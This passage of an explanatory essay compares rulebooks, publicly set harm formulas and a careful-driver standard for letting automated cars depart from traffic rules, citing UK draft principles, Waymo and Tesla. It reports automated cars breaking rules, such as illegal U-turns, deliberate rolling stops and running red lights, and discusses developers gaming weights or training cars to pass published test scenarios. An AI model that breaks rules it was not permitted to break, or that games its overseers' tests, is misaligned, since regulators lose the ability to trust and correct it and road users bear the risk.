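There is good reason not to let developers set the main priorities. In another of their examples, a car that cannot avoid a collision ranks crashes that would be its fault as worse than others, so it hits an obstacle in its own lane rather than an oncoming vehicle. That may be the right choice, but a company could adopt the same ranking just to limit its liability, regardless of which crash would hurt people more.

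Later work has refined the method. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) ranks rules so that the planner can compare any two, and scores violations from 0 to 1. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes, and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines ranking with temporal logic. In *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, the order of the rules can depend on the vehicle's role. For an ambulance on duty, progress may rank above the road rules, allowing it to drive against traffic.

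### Results so far

Engineers and lawyers have encoded a large part of at least one traffic code. Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center worked with a car manufacturer, a law firm and a software company on the German rules for motorway driving, and report the results in a chapter of Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2022). They put 111 of more than 160 relevant rules into logical form, using over 600 defined terms, and encoded 62% of the 111 completely. The rest depended on terms they could define only partly or not at all, about half of which were vague legal concepts. They tested 26 rules in simulation.

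Manas and Paschke tested their system on two kinds of exception, using recorded and hand-edited scenarios. It was slow, taking about 2.7 seconds to evaluate each rule, during which a car at 30 mph would travel 36 metres. They suggest running the check only when something triggers it, such as the appearance of a priority vehicle. They assumed that the car had recognised the exceptional situation correctly.

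By 2026 researchers were working with ranked rules in real time. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) presents a planner and a catalogue of 25 rules for evaluating it. The rules include numerical thresholds, such as a gap of 0.5 metres to other vehicles, subject to a scaling factor. But a long list can look more complete than it is, and some of these entries are thin. The catalogue ranks yielding to priority traffic on the same low level as limits on jerky driving, and estimates compliance from proximity and speed. Its rule on lane selection is a placeholder that no car can violate.

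Planners do not reliably learn explicit rules from ordinary training. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) tested them in simulation on 29 types of traffic-sign scenario and scored them on both obeying the sign and completing the route. Standard planners scored between 2.9% and 9.0%. After further training aimed at the rules, one planner reached 72.3%. This was close to the 80.0% of the best expert program, which had information that ordinary planners lack. On scenarios with obstacles, the score rose from 3.7% to 90.8%.

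Most of the retrained planner's remaining failures did not break the law. Over 5,800 runs, it complied with the signs 96.6% of the time, but in about a quarter of the runs it obeyed the sign and still failed to navigate properly. Compliance was lowest, about 81%, at pedestrian crossings and roundabouts, where the right action depends on what other people are doing. These results are encouraging for teaching cars explicit rules, but they are weaker evidence about exceptions, because following a sign is easier than deciding when to disregard it.

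### Vague conditions and incomplete lists

Prakken thinks logic can represent the structure of traffic law well, including its conflicts and priorities. His objection concerns the wording of the conditions. Dutch drivers may use the hard shoulder only in an "emergency", and must stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping is "not reasonably possible". A logical rule can contain these words, but the car still has to decide whether they fit the situation. Rule 2 has the same problem if its author keeps the phrase "with caution".

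He also argues that a rule-based system cannot recognise the need for an exception unless someone has specifically programmed it. Dutch law has a general provision against endangering or obstructing traffic, which overrides the detailed rules whenever following them would cause danger. A programmer could add that provision as a final exception, but deciding when it applied would take most of the judgement that the list was supposed to replace. Past court decisions are too few and too varied to settle when it applies.

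Prakken's own reply is that a car needs only a policy that keeps it within the law, not the full legal meaning of a vague term. Government and industry could agree on standard policies, perhaps drawing on insurers' guidelines. German drivers already use half the speedometer reading in metres as a rule of thumb for a sufficient following distance, which gives 50 metres at 100 km/h. Manas, Keser and Knoll describe another approach, setting thresholds from large records of human driving. This makes the car's behaviour familiar to other drivers, but the car can also copy their bad habits.

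Companies could abuse these thresholds. If "stalled" means stationary for three seconds, rule 2 lets the car overtake a queue at a red light whenever the other lane is empty. A developer could defend the number as a technical choice while its cars saved time by passing queues. But a regulator can see a written threshold, ask for the reasons behind it and compare it with other companies' thresholds. That is much harder when the same preference is encoded in a trained network.

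For cases that remain doubtful, Westhofen and colleagues wrote each rule in two versions, one that detects definite compliance and one that detects definite violation. Their rule on following distance applies only "generally", so the violation version excludes convoys and speeds of up to 10 metres per second. A car that follows too closely at 8 metres per second is therefore neither definitely compliant nor definitely in violation. Developers could make the car follow the compliance version where possible, and regulators could penalise only definite violations. This would narrow the dispute to the cases in between, which a person could review.

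The safe default can also cause problems. Prakken recalls that Californian police stopped a Google car for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a long queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed for safety, but the police considered it an obstruction. Waiting behind a stalled van is usually harmless, but not when an ambulance is stuck behind the waiting car. The default for each rule should depend on which mistake would do more damage, and that can vary with the situation.

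A threshold also can't help with a situation that nobody listed. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, rule 2 does not apply, because a tree is not a stalled vehicle. Replacing "stalled vehicle" with "obstruction" would cover the tree, but the car would then have to judge whether a cardboard box or a slow-moving tractor counts. Broadening an exception covers more cases but leaves more to the car's judgement. Rule writers can add new cases as they come up, but until they do, the car has to wait or ask a person for help.

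## The case for weighing harms by a publicly set formula

If a car could weigh harms, its rules would not need a separate exception for crossing the line to pass a fallen tree. The car would estimate the likely harm from staying in its lane and from crossing the line, and choose the less harmful option. Reed and colleagues propose that cars decide this way, using a formula they call an ethical goal function. Engineers would still build the software that estimates the risks, but a public body would consult citizens and decide how much each kind of harm counts, including a broken rule or a minute's delay. Someone whom voters can remove would therefore set these values, and the car would apply them to situations nobody had listed.

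### Recommendation 4

The proposal builds on the work of an expert group that advised the European Commission, on which Reed and two of his co-authors sat. In Recommendation 4 of *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) argue that traffic rules are a means to road safety and not an end in themselves, so safety may sometimes require a car to break one. They ask policymakers and researchers to use manufacturers' data to identify such situations, and to choose between three responses:

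- Change the rule so that the car can act safely without breaking it.
- Have the car hand over control, so that a person decides whether to break the rule.
- Let the car break the rule if it can explain why, and leave the courts to decide whether safety justified it.

When a car at a red light is blocking an ambulance, a government could amend the law on stop lines, require a person to decide, or let the car roll forward and have its developer defend the choice afterwards.

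The group did not accept comfort or efficiency as a reason for breaking a rule. This is stricter than Zhang and colleagues' definition of discretionary action, which counts traffic flow as a proper purpose. The group also wanted companies to record each case for later analysis, and to hand control to a person only if that person had enough time and information to use it responsibly.

Bonnefon and colleagues did not explain how a car would make such a choice. They asked researchers to study whether it is reasonable to expect a machine to interpret norms and balance them against each other. Reed and colleagues offer the goal function as an answer to that question.

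### How a goal function would reach the car

Reed and colleagues suggest that an international body, such as the United Nations' Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, should create a common framework. Each country's transport ministry would then set its own values, and an elected minister would answer for them. Researchers would first test candidate functions in simulation, including in rare events, and show the public how the cars behaved. A car crossing a border would switch to the next country's values. If the public rejected how the cars behaved, the government could change the function or withdraw the cars' permission to drive.

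If the function ran only in exceptional situations and the ordinary rules governed everything else, someone would have to describe those situations in advance. Reed and colleagues point out that exceptional situations are by definition the ones nobody anticipates. Running the function all the time avoids this problem, but it also means that the car compares obeying with disobeying at every red light and solid line, so a badly chosen weight would affect ordinary trips as well as emergencies.

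### Augmented utilitarianism

Under utilitarianism, the best action is the one that produces the most well-being. A goal function based on this idea alone would score only outcomes. In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, Aliman and Kester (2019) warn that such scoring can produce results nobody wanted. In one of their examples, a machine with the goal of making all people happy kills everyone, since no unhappy people then remain. A car with the sole goal of minimising injuries on its trips might never drive at all.

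Their alternative, augmented utilitarianism, scores the whole event, including who acts, what they do, what results, and how the people doing the scoring experience it. Suppose a car mounts the kerb outside a café without touching anyone. A formula that counted only injuries would score this the same as staying on the road. Augmented utilitarianism could also factor in the broken rule, the car's speed, and the fright it gave someone at a pavement table.

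Despite its name, Aliman and Kester's framework leaves people to decide what their society should value. Aliman and Kester suggest that people experience simulated scenarios first, perhaps in virtual reality, because people are poor at predicting how they will feel about an outcome. Leaving the values open helps a government whose citizens hold different moral views. It is also a weakness, because almost any set of weights fits the framework, so no one can use it to show that a particular set is wrong.

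Aliman and Kester accept that a goal function can only approximate people's values, since nobody can ask the public about every situation. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019), they add that the function should reflect the variety of human moral judgements. That is hard in a car, which has to act on one set of weights at a time.

### Mounting the kerb, in harm points

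The weights in this example are invented. Suppose a serious collision counts as 100 harm points, breaking the rule against driving on the pavement counts as 2, and each minute of delay counts as 1. The car multiplies the 100 points by the probability of a serious collision, then adds any points for breaking the rule or for delay.

A lorry on a hill starts to roll back towards an automated car. The car estimates a 10% chance of a serious collision if it stays put, and a 0.5% chance of seriously hurting someone on the pavement if it slowly mounts the kerb.

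- Staying put: 10% × 100 = 10 points.
- Mounting the kerb: 0.5% × 100 = 0.5 points, plus 2 for the breach, which makes 2.5.

The car mounts the kerb. Suppose instead that a delivery van is blocking the street but will move in a minute, and nobody is in danger. Waiting scores 1 point of harm and mounting the kerb still scores 2.5, so the car waits. If the developer raises the weight on delay from 1 to 3, waiting scores 3 points and the car mounts the kerb to save a minute.

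| Situation | Points per minute of delay | Cost of staying | Cost of mounting | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry rolling back | 1 | 10 | 2.5 | Mounts the kerb |
| Van blocking the street | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | Waits |
| Van blocking the street | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | Mounts the kerb to save time |

The developer has changed one number. The car's view of the street, its risk estimates and its response to the rolling lorry are unchanged, so a regulator who tested only emergencies would notice nothing. Cutting the penalty for the breach from 2 points to 0.4 would have the same effect, since the total penalty would then be 0.9 points for mounting and 1 for waiting. A company could describe either change as routine tuning.

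Even with the original weights, the car mounts the kerb if the van is going to block the street for three minutes, because waiting then counts for 3 points. Whenever a formula adds delay to other harms, a long enough delay will justify a breach. To respect Recommendation 4, the public body would have to leave delay out of any comparison in which one option breaks a rule. The car might then wait behind an abandoned van until a person intervened, as it would under strict obedience.

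The ambulance is a harder case because delaying it can injure the patient. If the public body assumed a 3% chance that waiting would seriously harm the patient, waiting would count as 3 points of harm and the car would mount the kerb. At 2%, it would wait. The car cannot tell whether the patient has a broken wrist or a stopped heart, so someone would have to choose an average risk, and a difference of one percentage point would change what every car did. Still, doctors and ambulance crews could challenge a published figure.

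Someone outside the company therefore has to be able to inspect the weights in the software running in cars, including every change to them. A company could still use the official weights but cheat on the estimates. If its software predicted a three-minute wait whenever one minute was likely, the car would mount the kerb just as if the weight on delay had tripled. An inspector would also need to compare the predicted waits and risks with what happened, and to test the car in everyday delays as well as emergencies.

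### The passenger's ethical knob

The ethical knob that Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed would let the passenger choose some of these weights. Each mode would have its own insurance arrangements, so passengers who favoured their own safety might have to pay more for insurance. Reed and colleagues object that the knob endangers pedestrians and places a heavy responsibility on the user. They would not let users alter the goal function at all.

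Insurance can compensate a pedestrian who is injured because of a selfish setting, but it does not reduce the extra risk, which the pedestrian never agreed to take. A participant in a later British workshop on self-driving buses similarly ranked other road users' safety above passengers' because those road users had not chosen to take part.

Reed and colleagues would still let manufacturers sell cars with a sporty or comfortable character, as long as the cars stayed within the public function. Character can be kept separate from that function when it means firm suspension or brisk acceleration on an empty road. But a sporty mode that puts a higher value on the passenger's time is an ethical knob, so the law would have to fix the weight on delay as well as the weights on injury.

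### Asking the public for the weights

Reed later tried to find out what a publicly set function would contain. In *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,502 responses to an online survey about a self-driving bus in a British city and held two workshops in London with 15 people in total. Respondents rated their agreement with 30 statements on a scale from 0 to 10.

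Respondents tended to oppose risks and breaches that would only save time. Their average agreement with letting a late bus take more risks to catch up was only 3.39. They mostly agreed (7.68) that the bus should not cross double white lines to avoid holding up traffic behind a cyclist, but agreed (7.32) that it should cross them to avoid hitting a pedestrian. These answers match Recommendation 4 and give a public body good grounds for keeping convenience out of the calculation.

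Workshop participants and survey respondents differed over whether the bus should always obey the rules of the road. Workshop participants said it must, and most still put the law first when the organisers added an ambulance stuck behind the bus at a red light. Survey respondents tended to favour breaking the rules in such a case. They were divided over whether the bus should put its passengers first in an unavoidable collision, with an average score of 5.23 and a quarter choosing the midpoint. Reed, Houghton and colleagues concluded that for many topics people could not agree on a mathematical description of how the vehicles should behave.

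These results are only a rough guide to British public opinion, because the researchers recruited most respondents through Facebook and workshop participants often understood the same scenario differently. The method also couldn't have produced weights, because strong agreement that safety matters more than time doesn't show how many minutes saved would justify a 1% risk of injury.

The researchers suggest a better method, which could produce numerical weights by showing people simulated scenarios that change in response to their answers. Suppose people accept mounting the kerb only when staying put carries more than a 2.5% risk of a collision. If a collision counts as 100 points and mounting the kerb carries a 0.5% risk of one, they are giving the breach a weight of 2 points. But different people would switch at different risks, and a minister would still have to decide whether to use the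 average or give more weight to those most exposed, such as pedestrians.

That choice is contentious. The 2023 study found broad support for protecting all road users equally. Bonnefon and colleagues would allow governments to require extra caution around groups such as cyclists if they suffer a disproportionate share of the harm. They argue that this corrects an existing inequality without valuing a cyclist's life more highly. A goal function could follow either view, but the public body would have to pick one.

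No government appears to have adopted a goal function for automated cars. Reed and colleagues wrote in 2021 that legislators had not provided one. The 2023 study, which its researchers called a first attempt, did not produce a formula that a ministry could enact.

### Could a car learn the values instead?

Reed and colleagues argued in 2021 that people must write the goal function because a car cannot learn it. They wrote that no set of training examples can cover every situation, and that a car trained on examples will not learn the values behind them, so it cannot apply those values to new cases or justify its actions. Driving models have changed a great deal since then.

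The chipmaker NVIDIA describes one of the newer designs in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model uses camera images and the car's recent motion to write a short reason for its next manoeuvre, then plans a path for about six seconds ahead. To create training examples, annotators find the moment in a video when the driver made a decision. They note what prompted it, using only what was visible beforehand, then choose the decision from a fixed list and combine the two into a sentence. Later in training, a separate AI model grades the reasons, and the driving model is rewarded for good reasons and for paths that match them. On difficult scenes, the driving model planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only paths, and it ran in real time in road tests.

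One decision on the list is an "out-of-lane nudge", a brief, intentional crossing of a lane line to get round a blockage. Annotators can record whether the line is solid or broken, but the definition does not require the crossing to be legal. A model could therefore learn from human drivers to cross solid lines, and produce a sensible reason each time, without anyone having decided that it should.

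By 2026 NVIDIA had released a larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, for commercial use. NVIDIA reports that it can produce a path, a reason and a short statement of intent, such as "yield" or "stop". The full model is meant for development work in the cloud, where companies can use it to train smaller models for cars.

A trained system can therefore now give reasons, but giving a reason is not the same as justifying a choice. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found, in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, that the reasons such models give are only weakly tied to the paths they take. Even if the tie were strong, "Nudge left because a lorry blocks the lane" would identify the obstacle without explaining why the breach was worth the risk to oncoming traffic. A goal function would record a penalty of 10 points for staying and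 2.5 for mounting, and a court could check both figures.

There is also some evidence that models can apply values that people give them in ordinary language. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose GPT-4.1 models on a scene in which a car is stuck behind a slow cyclist and a double solid line forbids overtaking. The study then added 13 kinds of consideration drawn from interviews with experts, including safety, legality, efficiency and fairness. The instructions always put avoiding physical harm first and told the model to weigh the rest against each other. Adding these considerations moved the models' choices towards overtaking, which most experts had recommended, although the models responded more to some circumstances than to others.

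The result weakens the claim that only a mathematical formula can apply human values to a new situation. It does not show that the models had good judgement, since the researchers picked the model and prompting method that best matched the experts in one of the test scenes. The experts' answer also poses a problem for Recommendation 4, because they were willing to break the law partly for efficiency and comfort. The British survey respondents opposed crossing double white lines to pass a cyclist, though the cyclist in their scenario was riding faster than the one in the experts' scenario. A company that consulted only experts could end up with cars that break rules the public wants them to keep.

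Developers can also train models on rewards inferred from human driving or people's ratings, so the claim that a car cannot learn a goal function now looks too strong. But a function learned from drivers would also pick up their impatience, and outsiders might find its weights hard to interpret. The better argument for a public formula is that voters can hold someone responsible for it and inspectors can check it.

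A developer could combine the two approaches by letting a trained model propose manoeuvres and using the public function to accept or reject them. But trained software would still have to estimate the 10% and 0.5% in the kerb example, and its estimates are likely to be least reliable in the rare situations for which Reed and colleagues want a goal function.

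## The case for human-like judgement under a general standard

A fourth view is that automated cars should drive as a good human driver would, and that courts and regulators should judge them by a general standard of careful driving. A good driver who comes across a fallen tree slows down, checks that the other lane is clear for long enough, and goes round. They do not need an exception that mentions trees, or a figure for the harm of crossing a line, to do this.

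British law already judges human drivers by a general standard, through the offence of careless driving. Such a standard covers the cardboard box and the slow tractor as well as the tree. It also applies whether the developer built the car with ranked rules, a formula or a trained network. The drawback is that developers use their discretion first and may learn only later whether they used it well.

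### The British standard

Britain has put a standard of this kind into law. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary must assess whether a vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally before authorising it to drive itself. A vehicle travels "legally" if it does so with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". This definition does not require perfect obedience, but it makes no separate allowance for justified infractions. A car that runs one red light a year because it misread the signal has the same infraction rate as a car that runs one a year to escape a runaway lorry, unless a court would excuse the second car's breach.

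The Act requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads than Britain would have without automated vehicles. The government published a draft in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation*. The draft set the standard at the level of the careful and competent driver, the lowest the Act allows.

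The consultation paper gives several reasons for not setting the standard higher than a careful and competent driver. The average includes people who drive drunk or distracted, so a careful and competent driver is already better than average. A United Nations regulation on automated driving uses the same standard, and the government expects it to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopt it. Nobody has defined a higher standard that a regulator could measure. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard unambitious, given what the machines can do. When the previous government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

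The public had until 9 September 2026 to comment, according to the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). Under the Act, the statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it. The government said in its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* that it plans to have the detailed regulations ready by the second half of 2027.

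### Traffic rules in the draft principles

The first of the draft's ten principles is that cars should drive "in accordance with traffic laws and the Highway Code", and it mentions speed limits, signs, road markings and temporary diversions. None of the ten principles sets out when a car may depart from a rule.

Two of the principles come close. Principle 3 calls for "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action to avoid or minimise harm", which could describe a swerve over a line to miss a child. Under principle 8, vehicles should detect and respond safely to instructions from emergency services and other authorised officials. That suggests a car should follow an officer who waves it through a red light, although the draft does not rank principle 8 above principle 1. The lack of a ranking matters less than it would in a rulebook, because the transport secretary must "have particular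 regard" to the principles when assessing a vehicle, and so could approve a car that follows the officer.

The draft does little to help an ambulance stuck behind a car at a red light. Principle 1 incorporates the Highway Code's advice to keep obeying traffic signs while making way, so a careful and competent driver would wait behind the line, just as a car that strictly follows the rules would.

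The standard allows more discretion where the law itself calls for judgement. A car has to decide how much to slow down in heavy rain, whether it is "necessary" to cross a solid line to pass a slow cyclist, and how long a van must stand still before it counts as stationary. As drafted, the British version of human-like judgement covers these legal discretionary actions well but offers little support for illegal ones, even those that many human drivers would consider reasonable.

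### A computer driver with a duty of care

In the United States, the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman propose a similar standard for the civil courts. *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) argues that legislators should create the legal category of a "computer driver". A court could find a computer driver negligent if it took less care than an attentive, unimpaired person would have in similar circumstances. The computer driver is a legal fiction, and the manufacturer would answer for its negligence because software cannot pay damages.

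The fiction solves a problem of American federalism. The federal government regulates vehicle equipment, while the states regulate drivers and decide who is liable after a crash. An automated driving system is equipment that does a driver's job, so it could come under either authority. Widen and Koopman want the states to remain responsible for liability when a machine replaces the human driver.

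Their proposal would also simplify ordinary claims. Suppose an automated car crosses a double yellow line to pass a van and hits a cyclist. In a product liability case over the car's design, the cyclist would usually have to prove a defect, which can mean hiring experts to examine the software. In a negligence case, the jury would ask whether an attentive driver would have pulled out. Koopman's *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) keeps product liability for its more usual role and uses negligence for the everyday mishaps that human drivers now cause. He expects this to disrupt existing law far less.

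A good safety record would not excuse a careless manoeuvre, just as a surgeon with excellent results is still negligent if they operate on the wrong knee. Koopman and Widen list avoiding negligent driving and being no more dangerous than human drivers overall as separate requirements. Separating them is sensible because a company could otherwise use its cars' low crash rate to excuse any particular shortcut.

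Negligence law would not deal with every abuse, however, because people generally sue only when someone has been harmed. If a fleet regularly drives through the last moment of a red light and hits nobody, there is no injured person to bring a claim, even if the company's motive is commercial. The duty of care would make the company pay for crashes, but police and regulators would still have to deal with abuses that have no victim.

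### How a trained planner learns judgement

A developer who wants a car to drive like a person can train its planner on recordings of people driving. This training usually has two stages, and the planner can learn to break rules in either one.

The first stage is imitation. The developer collects recordings that pair a scene with the path the human driver took. The planner assigns a probability to each path it might take, and training adjusts it to make the human's path more probable. In its simplest form, training minimises this quantity:

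*Loss = −Σ log p(human's path | scene)*

The sum runs over all recorded scenes. The loss falls as the planner gives higher probabilities to what people did, so the planner can pick up habits that nobody thought to write down, such as edging forward to show that it intends to turn, or leaving room for a parked car's door to open.

That formula doesn't measure whether the human's path was legal or wise. Suppose that, in 100 recordings of quiet junctions with stop signs, 60 drivers rolled through slowly and 40 stopped. If the scenes look alike, the planner minimises its loss by assigning a 60% probability to rolling through. If the car then always takes the most probable path, it will roll through every time, so imitation can exaggerate a common bad habit as well as copy it.

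Recordings also often don't show the driver's reasons. One driver may cross a solid line because an officer outside the camera's view waved them across, and another because they were impatient. If the two clips look the same, the planner learns only that people sometimes cross solid lines there.

A planner trained by imitation can also drift slightly off course into a position that no recorded driver was ever in, where it has no good example to follow and its errors grow. Developers therefore often add a second stage of training, in which the planner practises, usually in simulation, and receives a score for each attempt. This stage makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. It can correct bad habits, as it did for the retrained planner in the traffic-sign tests, but it can also strengthen them.

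Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner earns 1 point for every second it saves and loses 2 points for failing to stop at a stop sign. Rolling through saves 3 seconds, for a net gain of 1 point, so training makes rolling through more common. If the penalty were 5 points instead, rolling through would lose 2 points overall, and the planner would learn to stop.

These numbers resemble the weights in a goal function, but they are harder to inspect. A car that uses a goal function stores the weights and applies them as it drives. A reward applies only during training, when it shapes millions or billions of settings in the network, and the finished car need not contain the figure 2 anywhere. A regulator looking for a reward that favoured speed would have to ask for the training records or infer it from how the car drives.

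The British government has partly anticipated the problem of bad habits. Under Principle 10 of the draft statement, any human driving data used to judge whether a vehicle travels safely should sufficiently represent British drivers "who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Developers could apply the same test to their training data, but they would have to filter it carefully. If they deleted every clip in which someone crossed a solid line, they would also lose clips of drivers lawfully passing a broken-down lorry, and the planner would have few examples of the situations in which it most needs judgement.

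### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo's robotaxis used to be known for their caution, but by late 2025 the company had made them "confidently assertive", according to its product director, Chris Ludwick, in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). Ludwick said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that Waymo needed more assertive ones to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. One regular passenger recalled sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She had avoided taking Waymos downtown, but now found that they manoeuvred as well as a human Uber driver.

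Other people noticed less welcome changes. Bindley describes a Waymo at a four-way stop that set off alongside the car next to it to avoid waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. A pedestrian noticed a Waymo begin to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. In San Bruno, two police officers watched a Waymo make a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign. When they pulled it over, a Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker and promised to look into it.

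Waymo would not comment on particular breaches. Ludwick said the system "is designed to respect the rules of the road" but that the rules can conflict. He gave the example of a delivery lorry stopped in the lane. Drivers should not cross a double yellow line, but they should not obstruct traffic either. A person would therefore go round the lorry, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

This is a reasonable defence of passing the lorry, which also helps everyone waiting behind. It does not explain the U-turn, since waiting for a legal place to turn would not normally obstruct anyone. It also does not explain a lane change without a signal, which saves no time and looks more like a fault than a policy. A careful and competent driver might well pass the lorry after checking for oncoming traffic, but would not turn under a no-U-turn sign. The general standard can separate these cases without a list,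 at least when the facts are this clear.

Waymo also told Bindley that its cars had driven 100 million driverless miles, with 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. That is strong evidence that the cars are safe overall. But the figures combine miles from before and after the change, so they cannot show how assertiveness affected the risk. They also do not show whether a particular breach had a proper purpose.

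Cossette Drossler, a San Francisco resident, heard from a friend about a Waymo that slowed at a junction without fully stopping, although Waymo says it designs its cars to stop completely. Drossler does the same when she considers it safe, and dislikes being stuck behind a car that stops when nobody is around. But she does not entirely trust a Waymo to judge the risk. A standard based on how people usually drive would let the car roll through, while one based on careful and competent driving would not, even though many otherwise careful people do it.

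### Tesla's rolling stops and driving profiles

Tesla once programmed that habit into its cars. From 2020, test versions of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver assistance system, could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. The feature worked only if the speed limits on the roads were 30 mph or lower and the system detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In early 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and removed the feature with a software update. Tesla reported no known crashes or injuries from the feature.

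The conditions made rolling stops less dangerous but did not give the feature a proper purpose. The law required a full stop, and the feature saved its users a few seconds. It was easy to identify and remove because engineers had written it as a separate function with a stated maximum speed. If a network learns to roll through junctions by imitating people, there may be no such function to switch off, and the developer then has to train the behaviour out and test whether it has gone.

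Tesla later offered profiles that let the driver choose how briskly FSD drives. In October 2025 it added Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the Hurry profile. Choosing a profile is a milder version of the ethical knob. The general standard gives no obvious reason to ban a choice between two careful styles, but it would not allow a profile that went faster by exceeding the speed limit.

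FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, so judgement legally remains with the driver. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas, notes that the driver "remains fully responsible at all times", including for obeying traffic laws. The driver therefore answers for offences even though Tesla shapes how the car drives. This is fair only if the driver can see what the car is about to do and has time to stop it.

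The investigation focuses on this question. It began in October 2025 with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla with FSD engaged entered a junction against a red light, and at least some of the cars appeared to have stopped first. A driver who sees the car stop correctly has little reason to expect it to set off again on red. Other reports described cars moving into opposing lanes with little warning. The reports show no sign of a useful purpose, such as clearing the way for an ambulance, so these manoeuvres look more like misjudgement than a considered use of discretion.

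By December 2025 NHTSA had 80 reports, and in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) it asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timelines had to cover what the system perceived, planned and showed the driver, and how the driver responded. *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), from the Chinese news site Sina, reports that Tesla got an extension until 23 February 2026. As of early September, the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's process, and had not led to a recall.

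Widen and Koopman, in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, propose a way to divide responsibility when a person and a computer share the driving. They distinguish testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional modes. Their rules would set when responsibility passes from the computer to the person, and would prevent a court from blaming the person for reacting too slowly during a period after a handover. They warn that without such limits, a manufacturer could escape liability by blaming the human in the seat, even when its software drove in a way that would be negligent for a person.

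In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's driverless robotaxis, which have no supervising driver to blame, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that the petition concerns 1,000 vehicles and counts four incidents, none of them a crash. The evidence is thin, since the petitioner supplied only three links to video footage. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, appealing to human-like judgement would not help Tesla, because slowing down near children is a basic part of careful driving.

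### What engineers can know beforehand

Critics object that a general standard provides guidance too late to be useful. An engineer has to decide now how long a car should wait behind a stopped van before crossing the line, and can't work out from "careful and competent" whether to choose five seconds or sixty. If a court decides three years later that five was too short, the whole fleet will have been making the same mistake in the meantime.

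The British call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving, and members of the public in six workshops often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. But people in both could readily describe how such a driver behaves. They mentioned anticipating hazards, adjusting speed to the conditions and dealing safely with other road users. The government's answer is therefore to turn the standard into behaviours that an assessor can test before authorising a vehicle.

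Driving examiners already make similar judgements. They can fail a learner for hesitating too long or pulling out too soon, without a formula for the right moment. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the country's vehicle approval agency to adapt the examiners' framework for automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilots. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an approach that defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the national training programme for driving examiners. This benchmark is more demanding than an ordinary licence and more concrete than the phrase "careful and competent" alone.

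This reply is convincing for everyday driving. It works less well for rare events, because a test drive is unlikely to include an ambulance trapped at a red light. A regulator could test rare events in simulation. For the stopped van, it could vary the waiting time, the view ahead and the speed of oncoming traffic, then publish which versions experienced examiners considered acceptable. Engineers would get practical limits without anyone having to define "careful". The regulator would have to keep some scenarios secret, or companies could train their cars mainly to pass the published ones.

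The government considered a numerical target instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It rejected this because early fleets will be too small to produce reliable statistics, and because collision figures become available only after the cars are on the road. Such a target would not have helped the engineer with the van either, since a car could wait for many different lengths of time and still have an excellent collision rate.

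Even a well-tested standard leaves a range of acceptable behaviour, and a company can exploit it. If examiners would accept any wait between 10 and 60 seconds, an operator could set every car to 10 because faster trips earn more. Each manoeuvre would pass on its own. A regulator that objected would have to compare the company's choices across thousands of trips, or narrow the range. The consultation paper suggests that the principles could help the regulator of vehicles already in use decide when to investigate or impose a sanction, but it leaves explainability to other parts of the rules. An examiner who watches a car cross the line can judge how carefully it did so, but can't tell whether the software took the van for a broken-down vehicle or the back of a queue.

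## Do driverless cars recognise when the ordinary rules no longer apply?

A car can only use discretion well if it detects that a situation is exceptional. An exception for police signals is useless if the software classifies the officer as an ordinary pedestrian. A formula for weighing harms gives the wrong answer if the software classifies a closed lane as open. Even a car that strictly obeys the rules has to detect a closure before it can comply or request human help.

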